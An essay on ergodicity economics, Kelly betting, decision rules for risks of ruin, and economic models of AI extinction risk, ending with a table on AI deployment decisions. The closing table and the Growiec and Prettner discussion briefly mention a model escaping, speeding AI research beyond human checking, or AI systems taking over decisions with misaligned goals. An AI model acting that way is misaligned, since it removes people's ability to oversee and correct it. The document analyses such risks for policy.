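In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters describes a gambler who repeatedly bets everything he has on a fair coin. Heads increases his wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%.

One toss multiplies his expected wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But a head and a tail, in either order, multiply his actual wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A gambler who gets as many heads as tails therefore loses 10% every two tosses, or about 5% a toss.

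Suppose four gamblers start with $100 each, play two rounds and between them get each possible sequence once. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. The gap widens as they play on:

| Rounds | Average wealth, as a multiple of the stake | Typical (median) wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
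| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | About 10^21 | About 10^−23 | 0.01% |

After 100 rounds, more than half of the average comes from gamblers who have thrown at least 71 heads. Only about 1 in 62,000 gamblers does this, and each ends up with more than a million times his stake. A simulation with 1,000 gamblers would probably include none of them, so its average would fall far short of 131.

Peters calls a quantity ergodic if its time average, over a long run of one case, equals its ensemble average, over many parallel cases. Wealth in this game is non-ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is ergodic because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. That change averages ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053 a round, whether we follow one gambler for a million rounds or a million gamblers for one round.

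The ensemble average does describe a group that shares its winnings. If two gamblers toss separate coins and split their total equally after every round, their typical loss falls from 5% to about 0.2% a round. Three gamblers typically gain about 1.6% a round, and a very large group gains nearly the 5% ensemble average. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) mentions insurance and cooperation as ways to raise growth for this reason. Sharing achieves nothing if everyone bets on the same coin, because then they all win or lose together.

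### How much to stake

The gambler can also protect himself by betting less. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of his wealth a gambler should stake on each bet to make his wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* on Peters's coin, heads multiplies his wealth by 1 + 0.5*f* and tails by 1 − 0.4*f*. His long-run growth rate is:

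*g*(*f*) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*f*)

Growth is highest where the slope of this function is zero, which means 0.5/(1 + 0.5*f*) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4*f*). Multiplying out gives 0.5 − 0.2*f* = 0.4 + 0.2*f*, so *f* = 0.25 and he should stake a quarter of his wealth.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected growth per round | Long-run growth per round | Typical multiple after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
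| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 12.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 1 |
| 100% | 5% | −5% | 0.005 |

Expected growth keeps rising with the stake, so someone who looks only at expected wealth will bet everything. Long-run growth, however, peaks at a stake of 25% and falls to zero at 50%. Betting too much does far more damage than betting too little, since half the best stake still gives about three quarters of the best growth.

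Kelly's method also applies to the gambler with 10 units and a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet. He should bet 0.55 − 0.45, or 10%, of his money each time. His first bet of one unit is therefore right, but he should bet two units when he has 20, and less than one when he has fewer than 10. Betting a fixed fraction instead of a fixed one unit reduces his chance of eventually going broke from 13% to zero, provided that he can divide his money as finely as he likes.

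### From growth rates to advice

Gamblers and mathematicians knew long ago that expected wealth could be a poor guide. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game, now called the St Petersburg paradox, whose expected prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it. In the usual version, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each tail. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people maximize the expected *utility* of wealth, meaning its usefulness to them, and suggested that utility might grow with the logarithm of wealth. Someone with $1,000 would then pay up to about $11 to play.

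Peters gets the same logarithm without assuming anything about how much the gambler values money. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), he calls a gamble worth taking if the gambler's long-run growth rate is positive. If gains and losses multiply wealth, maximizing long-run growth means maximizing the average change in the logarithm of wealth. If they add or subtract fixed sums, as wages do, it means maximizing the average change in wealth itself. The right calculation therefore depends on how the gambler's wealth changes, not on his attitude to risk.

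Peters thinks economists went wrong by averaging over outcomes that one person can't experience. He says a person who maximizes an expected value acts as if he could share his winnings with copies of himself in parallel universes. He admits that the mathematics is old. He credits the gambling application to William Whitworth in 1870 as well as to Kelly, and describes his own "modest contribution" as framing it as a question of ergodicity.

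### Non-ergodicity without absorption, and the reverse

Non-ergodicity and the possibility of ruin are separate properties, and a process can have either without the other. They are easy to confuse, especially since Taleb has publicly endorsed Peters's work.

Peters's coin game is non-ergodic but has no absorbing state. Multiplying a positive number by 0.6 never gives zero, so a gambler who has thrown 100 tails in a row still has some money and could, with extraordinary luck, win everything back. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, write that maximizing expected value in this game "eventually leads to ruin for all players", which is true only in a looser sense of "ruin", because no player's wealth ever reaches zero.

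In practice, the looser sense may be close enough. Real money has a smallest coin, and a typical gambler who starts with $1,000 has less than a cent after about 220 rounds. After 100 rounds, he has at most a 7% chance of ever getting back to his original stake by betting everything each time. After another dozen rounds the chance is below 5%, so someone who treats that as negligible and counts only full recovery of the stake would call the outcome absorbing.

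His shrinking wealth dooms him, though, not the gap between the averages. A gambler who stakes 25% of his wealth each round also faces a gap, since after 100 rounds his expected wealth is 3.5 times what he started with and his typical wealth is 1.9 times. His wealth is non-ergodic, yet in the long run it grows without limit.

The fish stock in the three-state chain shows the reverse. With the probabilities given there, a sound stock survives for 1,200 years on average and then stays extinct. If each year counts as 1 when the stock is alive and 0 when it is extinct, the average for any one stock approaches 0 over a long enough period, because the years it was alive become a tiny part of the total. The average over many stocks on a late enough date also approaches 0. Peters allows this comparison because he uses the expected value after a process has settled, if it takes time to settle. The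 process is therefore ergodic by his definition, although ruin is certain.

If a finite chain has one absorbing state that can be reached from every other state, every path ends up there and has the same long-run average. A finite chain's long-run averages can differ between paths only if the chain has at least two disjoint closed sets of states.

Suppose a society will become either permanently free or permanently tyrannical, with equal probability. If freedom counts as 1 and tyranny as 0, the ensemble average is 0.5, but the time average in any one history is either 1 or 0. The process is non-ergodic because it has two closed sets. The process by which a country settles permanently on driving on the left or the right is non-ergodic for the same reason, but nobody would call either outcome ruin.

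| Example | Absorbing state or inescapable part? | Quantity | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that breaks down and gets repaired | No | Share of time working | Yes |
| Peters's coin | No | Wealth | No |
| Fish stock that eventually dies out | Yes | Share of time alive | Yes |
| Permanent freedom or permanent tyranny | Yes, two | Share of time free | No |

Non-ergodicity therefore can't distinguish processes that have absorbing states from those that don't. In a looser sense, a process is non-ergodic if it can't reach some states from others. This sense fits ruin better, but it also covers every one-way change.

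A gambler can go broke even if his winnings are ergodic. The gambler who makes fixed one-unit bets gains an average of 0.1 units a round, both over time and across gamblers, but still has a 13% chance of ruin. He can see from the two averages that the bet is favourable, but not that he might become unable to keep betting.

### When wealth can reach zero

Both ideas apply when a gamble can wipe out everything. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), by Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, points out that zero is a special state when wealth multiplies, because a person with nothing to reinvest cannot grow their wealth.

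Suppose a bet multiplies wealth by a million but has a one in a billion chance of taking everything. The logarithm approaches minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. In the average, that outcome outweighs any gain, however unlikely it is:

(1 − 10^−9) × ln 1,000,000 + 10^−9 × (−∞) = −∞

A person who maximizes long-run growth must refuse, at any price, a bet that risks total loss. Taleb and colleagues similarly demand that society avoid ruin whatever the sacrifice. Both rules are flawed because they can't rank two bets that both risk total loss.

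Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang gave an example in a 2020 reply to Peters, which a reader reproduced under the economist John Quiggin's blog post *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*. Someone with $10,000 has two options. The first reduces the money to half a cent in three rounds. The second gives a 99.9% chance of $10 million and a 0.1% chance of nothing. The growth rule favours the first, because the second carries a risk of ending with zero, which is less than half a cent.

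Peters could fairly answer that someone with no money today can usually recover if they can still earn wages. If "wealth" includes future earnings, the person who draws the 0.1% chance has not reached zero. But then the verdict, like that of the absorbing-state test, depends on what counts as wealth and who can supply more, and the mathematics of growth doesn't settle either question. Extinction is a better candidate for a true zero, so the infinite penalty would apply to it.

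Kelly betting also can't protect against extinction. A gambler avoids losing everything by keeping most of his money out of each bet, but people can't keep three quarters of humanity out of a risk that would kill everyone. A settlement that could survive without Earth might be one way to keep some people out of it. Until one exists, everyone is at stake, and the only choices are whether to take the risk and how to reduce it.

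### What economists dispute

Peters and Adamou show that their approach and expected utility theory often recommend the same choice. When the utility function transforms wealth into a quantity whose changes are ergodic, maximizing expected utility also maximizes long-run growth. That function is linear when gains add and logarithmic when they multiply. It is a square root for a process in between, where swings grow with wealth but less than proportionally. Almost any smooth utility function has a matching process, though some processes have no matching function.

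The disagreement is therefore mainly about where the function comes from. Economists usually treat it as a fact about the person, whereas Peters and Adamou derive it from the person's circumstances. They go too far when they add that people who use the wrong function fail by their own standard ("expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility"). Someone who values every dollar equally and keeps betting everything on Peters's coin accepts an almost certain loss for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. Most of us would find that foolish, but it gives him the highest possible average, which is what he wanted.

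Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the theories on a standard investment problem. Let *μ* be the expected return on shares, *r* the return on a safe asset and *σ* the volatility of shares. Under the growth rule, an investor puts a fraction (*μ* − *r*)/*σ*² of wealth into shares. A common form of expected utility theory divides this fraction by the investor's risk aversion, *γ*. With returns of 7% and 2% and volatility of 20%, the growth rule gives 125%, which means borrowing to buy shares. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 would invest about 42%. The answers agree only when *γ* is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility.

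A cautious investor may know that the growth rule would probably make him richer in the end and still prefer another strategy, because he dislikes the losses along the way or would lose too much if he finished behind. Toda cites the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson, who warned in 1974 against thinking that many repetitions make logarithmic utility right for everyone.

Toda's main criticism is that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions. He asks what advice follows from it for someone deciding how much to spend and save at each stage of life, a routine problem in economics. That is a fair question about the theory's scope, but calling the theory "pseudoscience" seems too strong, since Toda himself derives a testable prediction from it and experimenters have tested another.

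Doctor, Wakker and Wang argue that people can weigh outcomes that may never happen without believing in parallel universes. We do this whenever we plan. They add that expected utility theory concerns single choices, and that economists use other models when time matters. The theory usually rests on the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which require a person's preferences to be consistent and don't assume that any gamble will recur.

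In *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, the economist Rao argues that the growth rule treats one toss of Peters's coin as if the gambler would keep tossing it forever with all his money. The rule therefore gives the same answer for an offer of one toss and an offer of two that he must take together, although a sensible person might accept one and refuse the other. Rao also asks why everyone should want the fastest growth. Professional gamblers may want it, but friends at a poker table probably don't. He would prefer to say that the rule follows *if* people want to maximize growth.

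### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder and colleagues tested whether people change their attitude to risk when the rules for gains and losses change. Twenty people took part in Copenhagen, but one fell asleep and another failed to learn the task, leaving 18. They attended on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) of real money.

On both days, participants lay in a brain scanner and watched abstract images change their wealth. On one day, each of nine images added or subtracted a fixed sum, up to 428 kroner. On the other, each multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, ranging from roughly a half to two. Nobody told them about the difference. They then chose between two gambles 312 times a day, with each gamble giving an equal chance of two images. They didn't see the results. At the end, a computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random and applied them.

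Meder and colleagues estimated each person's risk aversion on a scale where 0 means valuing every krone equally and 1 means logarithmic utility. Growth theory predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and every participant was more cautious on the multiplicative day. The average increase was 1.001, close to the predicted 1.

The simplest comparison fit the theory less well. In 25 of the 312 choices, a person with linear utility would choose differently from one with logarithmic utility. In those 25, participants mostly made the logarithmic choice on the multiplicative day (72% of the time), as the theory predicts. On the additive day they made it 49% of the time, although the theory predicts a clear preference for the linear choice.

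Critics argued that participants might have guessed their hidden wealth differently on the two days. The experimenters had also discarded image sequences that took wealth below zero or above 5,000 kroner, and this exclusion affected the two days differently. Doctor, Wakker and Wang objected that the experiment applied a theory of single choices to a series of choices. They also noted that researchers had been finding violations of expected utility theory for decades, so finding another did not show that Peters was right.

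*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports separate choice experiments in which people were more cautious in the multiplicative setting only when they had to decide quickly.

The strongest evidence comes from a preregistered replication. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, analysed 58 participants, who each made 160 choices in each setting. This time participants saw their wealth change after every choice, and their pay depended on their final wealth. The group estimates were 0.10 and 1.06, and all 58 people became more cautious when gains multiplied. People who were relatively cautious in one setting tended to be so in the other, so personality still mattered, but less than the setting did.

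The replication answers several of the criticisms, although it isn't independent. Peters is one of its authors, and so is Oliver Hulme, who worked on the original experiment.

Both designs also allow a simpler explanation, that participants merely ranked the images from worst to best and chose the pair with the better average rank. In the original, Meder and colleagues spaced the images evenly, by kroner on the additive day and by ratio on the multiplicative day. A participant who used ranks alone would therefore have made the choices growth theory predicts on both days, without any thought of the long run. The spacing in the replication was less regular but still roughly even. Skjold and colleagues ruled out some simple habits, such as repeating a choice after a win, but their test of whether people had learned the images required only a ranking.

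Even if participants did understand growth, the experiments show how people act in a game, not how they ought to act. They also contain no ruin, because multiplying wealth by a positive factor can't bring it to zero, and nobody could lose money they had brought with them. Testing how people respond to a small chance of losing everything would require a different experiment.

### One civilization, few choices

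Part of Peters's argument applies even better to humanity than to a gambler. Gamblers can pool their winnings, and countries can insure one another against floods and crop failures, but humanity can't share its losses with other Earths. An average over possible worlds includes prosperity that people in the unlucky worlds will never have.

Pooling also becomes harder as countries grow more alike. When each country runs its own experiment, the successful ones can help the others, as with gamblers who toss separate coins. But if they all adopt the same technology with the same hidden flaw, it could harm them all at once, and none might be able to help the others.

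But the case for the growth rule depends on repetition. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) notes that the person who maximizes growth becomes more likely to be the richest as the number of gambles rises. Suppose one gambler stakes 25% of his wealth on each toss of Peters's coin, while a second stakes everything on the same tosses. The second gambler is ahead half the time after five rounds, but only about 4% of the time after 100. A civilization that faces only five momentous choices can't rely on luck averaging out.

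Long-run growth can be a reasonable guide even when the choices differ, as long as no single one could outweigh all the rest. A government makes thousands of decisions about spending, trade and research, many of which multiply the same national wealth, and none dominates. Some quantities add instead of multiplying. If each vaccination campaign saves some number of lives and doesn't affect the next, expected lives saved is a sensible measure even for one country over time.

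A society may still refuse a single toss of Peters's coin, because losing 40% of national income could mean hunger, while gaining 50% might mean bigger houses. This is Daniel Bernoulli's argument that an extra dollar matters more to the poor, and it applies even if the bet is never repeated.

The time average also fails over a very long future. Under a constant hazard, humanity eventually dies out, so the average value of all future centuries approaches zero whether the hazard is 20% or 0.1% a century. Someone who cared only about that average would have no reason to prefer the lower hazard. The expected value is more informative here, because Thorstad's sum of expected future centuries is larger under the lower hazard.

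Leaving out ruin and studying only the survivors is also unsafe. In one example, Peters and Adamou calculate a wealth distribution from only the paths that never touch a lower boundary. With their figures, about 7% of all paths would eventually touch it. Excluding those paths is legitimate for their purpose, which is to describe the wealth of those who remain, but a society that planned its future the same way would leave out the outcome it most needed to avoid.

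Anyone who presents an expected value for humanity's future can at least report the median outcome and the chance of early ruin with it. In the most hopeful version of the time of perils, where the danger lasts only two centuries, humanity's expected future is about 6,400 centuries. The median is about 2,500 centuries, and humanity has a 36% chance of not surviving the first two.

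## Choosing a decision rule when ruin is possible

People need a decision rule to determine how much risk of ruin they should accept, because neither expected value nor long-run growth settles this. They can forbid any act that might cause ruin, cap the risk at a fixed limit, or weigh it against the benefits. To weigh it, they multiply the probability of ruin by the continuation value that would be lost, and go ahead only if the benefits are larger than this expected loss.

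### From a ban to a cap

A ban on options that risk ruin works if at least one option carries no such risk. Usually every option carries some, and counting ruin as an infinite loss doesn't help people choose between two risky options. One alternative is to always choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin and use other benefits only to break ties, but this can give absurd answers. If one energy policy were a trillionth less likely than another to end in extinction, a government would have to choose it even if it halved everyone's income.

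Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero. But setting a threshold for "practically zero" turns the ban on risks of ruin into a cap on their probability.

A cap on each decision should follow from a limit on the total. Let *q* be the highest acceptable risk of ruin over *N* decisions, and *h* the limit for each one. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *h*)^*N*, which has to equal 1 − *q*. Taking the *N*th root gives:

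*h* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*N*)

For a total of 1% over 1,000 decisions, *h* is 1 − 0.99^0.001, or about 1 in 100,000.

| Number of decisions | Limit for each if the total is 1% | Limit for each if the total is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 995 | 1 in 95 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 99,500 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 9,950,000 | 1 in 949,000 |

Dividing *q* by *N* gives almost the same limit when *q* is small. It is also slightly safer, because the chance of at least one disaster can't exceed the sum of the disasters' probabilities, whether or not they are independent.

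The shares needn't be equal. If one important decision takes half of a 1% total, the other 999 can still go ahead at about 1 in 200,000 each. But if the decisions never end, any constant limit above zero eventually makes ruin certain. The allowance would have to shrink, for example from 0.5% in the first century to 0.25% in the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1%. People in the tenth century would then have an allowance of about 1 in 100,000 for everything they did, and they might reasonably object that ours was so much larger.

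It is also hard to show that a new technology meets such a limit. Testers would need about 300,000 independent safe trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per trial is below 1 in 100,000. For most new technologies, they would have to rely instead on an argument about how the technology works.

### Pricing the future that would be lost

Let *V* be the value of the future if nobody acts, and *W* its value if the act succeeds. If ruin counts as zero, an act with probability *h* of ruin is worth taking when (1 − *h*)*W* is greater than *V*, which means:

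*h* < 1 − *V*/*W*

An act that would make the whole future 1% better therefore justifies a risk of ruin of just under 1%. Few acts improve the whole future that much, and smaller benefits justify much smaller risks. If the future lasts a million years, making one of those years 10% better justifies a risk of only 1 in 10 million.

This is ordinary expected value with a finite loss, and it can produce considerable caution. Two preprints from 2026 calculate how much in simple models. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a Markov chain in which an agent chooses an action at each step. The agent holds some number of units and is out for good if it reaches zero. It can gamble or take a safe action, which changes its holding by a fixed amount. It is risk-neutral, meaning it values every unit equally,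 and it discounts each step by 5%. At every level of holdings, Chen finds the action with the highest sum of immediate result and discounted value of the position that follows, a method named after Richard Bellman.

In the main example with good prospects, the safe action gains 1 unit. The gamble gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, so it gains 5.1 on average. An agent that looked only one step ahead would always gamble. But a single loss would ruin an agent with 30 units or fewer, so the best policy is to play safe in exactly those 30 states and gamble above them. The agent is cautious there both because ruin would end its future winnings and because ruin carries a penalty of 100 units. The future winnings are worth at most about 102 units, which is the discounted value of gambling forever with no danger of ruin.

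When both actions lose units on average, the advice reverses. In Chen's main example of decline, the "safe" action loses 16 units. The gamble gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. The agent should still gamble in the 16 states nearest to ruin, because there the "safe" action causes ruin at once, whereas the gamble gives a 40% chance of carrying on. No policy can avoid ruin forever in these conditions, but discounting makes later ruin less bad. In all 69 declining cases Chen tested, the agent gambled in the states nearest to ruin.

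Chen also finds that when the chance of winning is 65%, a loss lowers the value of the agent's future about twice as much as an equal win raises it, even far from ruin. Psychologists have measured a similar imbalance in people. The agent is less cautious than this sounds, because both effects shrink towards zero as it moves away from ruin, and it still gambles far from ruin.

The agent in this model knows all the odds and has only two actions, and nobody deciding for a civilization can count on either condition. Still, the model shows that the same goal can justify caution or a desperate gamble, depending on where the current course leads.

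Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, ask what fraction of his wealth a gambler should stake if he has to stop playing when his wealth falls to a threshold. He fixes the fraction in advance and leaves with a smaller sum if he hits the threshold. Unlike Chen's agent, he isn't risk-neutral, because he maximizes the expected logarithm of his final wealth. His loss at the boundary is finite, though, because he always leaves with something.

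Zhang and colleagues prove that if wealth moves continuously and the gambler could reach the boundary within the time he plays, his best stake is strictly below the Kelly fraction. The boundary lowers his expected result by *cP* + *mR*, where *P* is the probability that he hits the boundary, *c* is the penalty for hitting it, *m* is his growth rate, and *R* is the average playing time he misses. A larger stake raises both *P* and *R*. Growth peaks at the Kelly fraction, so betting slightly less barely reduces his growth but still makes him less likely to have to stop.

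In their main example, an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, the Kelly fraction is 10%. For a gambler who starts with 2.7 times the threshold and plays for a very long time, the best stake is about 6.8%. By their formulas, the smaller stake cuts his chance of ever hitting the threshold from 37% to 15% and lowers his growth rate by only a tenth.

If losses come in jumps, a gambler may do better to bet more than the Kelly fraction. Suppose the threshold is $100 and anyone who falls to it or below leaves with $90. A gambler with $105 who stakes 22% on an even-money bet and loses would have about $82, but he leaves with $90, so he avoids about $8 of the loss. Zhang and colleagues show that overbetting can help only when a loss can take wealth below the payout. The owners of a limited company can be in a similar position, since creditors bear any losses beyond what the owners invested.

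A decision-maker who uses expected values has good reason to be careful near ruin, even if the harm from ruin is finite. That reason is weaker if ruin will happen anyway or if someone else bears much of the loss.

### When avoiding ruin means acting

Waiting also carries some risk of ruin. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.998^100, or about 82%. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Toby Ord, a one in six chance of extinction over the coming century.

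Suppose a step such as adopting a new technology carries a one-off 2% risk of ruin but, if it succeeds, halves the background rate to 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving the century becomes 0.98 × 0.999^100, or about 89%. The step breaks even at a one-off risk of 1 − (0.998/0.999)^100, or about 9.5%. Anyone who wants to avoid ruin should therefore take it, if the figures are right and no better option is available.

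A ban on acts that risk ruin would stop people from taking the step, and so would a 1% cap on the risk of ruin from any single decision. Either rule would leave them more likely to die out than taking the step would.

The answer depends heavily on the horizon, because the risk comes at once and the benefit builds up over time.

| Horizon | Survival without the step | Survival with the step | Highest one-off risk worth taking |
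|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| 100 years | 82% | 89% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 14% | 36% | 63% |

The step improves the chance of survival only over periods longer than about 20 years. Over 1,000 years, even a step with a 63% chance of immediate ruin would leave the chance of survival about the same, which is a reason to doubt the assumptions. The result depends on the lower rate lasting a thousand years and on nobody finding a safer way to reach it in the meantime. If someone else would halve the background risk within 20 years anyway, a 2% immediate risk is too high.

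People can usually also choose to act later. If five years of work could reduce the one-off risk from 2% to 1%, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 88.7% to 89.1%.

### What economists conclude about AI

Economists have applied the pricing rule to AI that might make people much richer or wipe them out. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a simple model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. He finds that people should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a year's consumption, since Americans value it at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each.

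With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption would have to grow 55-fold to raise it from six years of consumption to ten. That would take 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the target falls to five years of consumption. Americans already value a year of life at more than that, so they should stop taking the risk immediately.

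The answer is also sensitive to risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a risk aversion of 2, extra consumption soon matters much less, and people should use the AI for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

Jones's other model has a one-off risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, assuming 2% annual growth and a 1% annual death rate if people don't use AI.

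| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | AI makes consumption infinite at once, with no health gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

When risk aversion is above 1, any year can only be so good, so even infinite consumption adds little, while longer lives add much more. Jones explains that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", so a person may reasonably accept some of one to avoid the other.

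With infinite consumption, risk aversion of 2 and very little discounting of the future, the highest acceptable risk falls to 3% if AI brings no health gains. Surprisingly, it rises to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because the longer lives of all future generations then outweigh almost everything else.

Jones points out that his models treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would reject that equivalence. So would anyone who uses absorbing states as the test of irreversibility, since the survivors of a disaster can rebuild. Jones notes that treating the two cases differently could lower the acceptable risk.

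*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches much stricter conclusions. P(doom) is the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. The paper compares growth of 1.75% a year under human control with much faster growth after AI systems take over the main decisions. It assumes that everyone dies at once if the systems' goals don't match human interests. With 30% growth after the takeover and a 3% discount rate, a planner acting for humanity would accept a risk of up to 45% if risk aversion is 1. The limit falls to 0.28% if risk aversion is 1.5 (the text says 0.0028%, but the table gives a probability of 0.0028) and to about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2.

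They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept it only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the danger instead builds up as consumption grows, the highest acceptable long-run risk is about 1 in 11,000 a year.

At a risk aversion of 2, Jones accepts a risk thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner do. Most of the difference comes from how the models value being alive. Jones sets that value to match what Americans seem to think a year of life is worth. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their model gives life no value at that minimum. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. If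 they used six, the highest risk they accept would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. Anyone who quotes either paper's threshold should therefore state the value of life it assumes.

Both models also treat the world without advanced AI as free of existential risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, they argue, further progress can lower the total risk by bringing safety technology sooner and making people rich enough to pay for it. They find that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also argue that faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. For example, if one level carries a 0.2% yearly risk, getting through it in 50 years instead of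 100 lowers the total risk from that level from 18% to 9.5%.

They expect risk to rise and then fall as people get richer, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. According to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers an early version of this argument, by Aschenbrenner alone, the best case for the time of perils. But he objects that danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas in reality it probably comes more from new technology. If so, higher spending on safety may not keep up with what others invent.

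Background risk can be added to Jones's formula. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction and successful AI would halve it. With a risk aversion of 2, no health gains and 10% growth, the highest one-off risk worth taking rises from about 5% to 9.4%. Halving the background risk therefore raises this limit by almost as much as the extra growth does.

The pricing rule also implies how much to spend on making AI safer. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's income per head. Jones (2025) finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, without counting future generations. In a draft of the chapter, Jones compares this spending with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the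 United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

### How people use and abuse each rule

A ban is easy to understand and hard to argue around. It suits acts that offer little benefit and have an obvious alternative, such as publishing instructions for making a deadly virus. It also helps keep people from talking themselves into going ahead under pressure. But opponents can use it to veto any new project by describing a barely possible way the project could end in ruin. They can also apply it only to new acts, although carrying on as before may be more dangerous.

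A cap on the risk of ruin is easier to delegate because a safety inspector can apply a limit of 1 in 100,000 without knowing what the future is worth, and a central authority can track the total. But people can evade the cap by splitting a project with a risk of 1 in 10,000 into ten parts that each pass. Ten companies may also each claim the full 1% allowance, which brings the total risk to almost 10%. A cap also allows acts with no benefit if they are safe enough, so somebody still has to ask whether the risk is worth taking.

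Pricing is the best rule for comparing action with delay, and the only one of the three that accounts for how much people gain, but many of its inputs are open to dispute. In the earlier example, someone who claimed that the background risk was 1% a year instead of 0.2%, and that the step would halve it, could justify a one-off risk of 40% instead of 9.5%. Chen's declining agent had good reason to gamble because its ruin was certain, but people who want to gamble have a motive to claim that ruin is certain for the rest of us too.

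Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will make the decision for everyone, and that these people's careers suggest they are exceptionally willing to take risks. If these decision-makers would also keep most of the gains and bear little of the loss, they have the same incentive to overbet as Zhang and colleagues' gambler.

One safeguard is to require anyone who proposes taking a risk to state what must be true for it to be worthwhile. For instance, a step that carries a one-off 2% risk of ruin but halves the background rate of ruin is worth taking over a century only if that background rate is above about 0.04% a year. Critics can then focus on whether the background rate is that high and whether the step would halve it.

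## Applying the line to AI deployment decisions

People who decide whether to deploy an AI system rarely have agreed figures for the background risk or the value of the future, so they need a test that requires less information. Five decisions show how far the absorbing-state line can help them. A company may upgrade a chatbot, or let an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions) change payments or hospital records. It may release a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), which lets anyone with a copy and enough computing power run the model. It may also train a more capable model. A government may hand one of its functions to AI.

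In the table, the system is humanity and the standard is still a world in which people are alive, can meet their needs and have a real say in their future.

| Decision | What nobody can undo | Path to ruin that someone could name | Treatment under the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrading a chatbot | Advice that users have already followed | None for a routine upgrade | Ordinary costs and benefits |
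| Giving an agent write access to payments or hospital records | Treatment based on a wrong record, and some lost payments | None for a single bank or hospital | Ordinary risk management |
| Releasing model weights | The spread of copies | Someone uses the model to make a weapon that kills nearly everyone | Precaution if the model could give serious help with such a weapon |
| Handing a state function to AI | Decisions already carried out | People lose the functions they would need to take power back | Precaution for those functions |
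| Training a more capable model | The spread of knowledge about how to build it | The model escapes, or speeds up AI research beyond what people can check | Precaution before training starts |

### What each decision puts at risk

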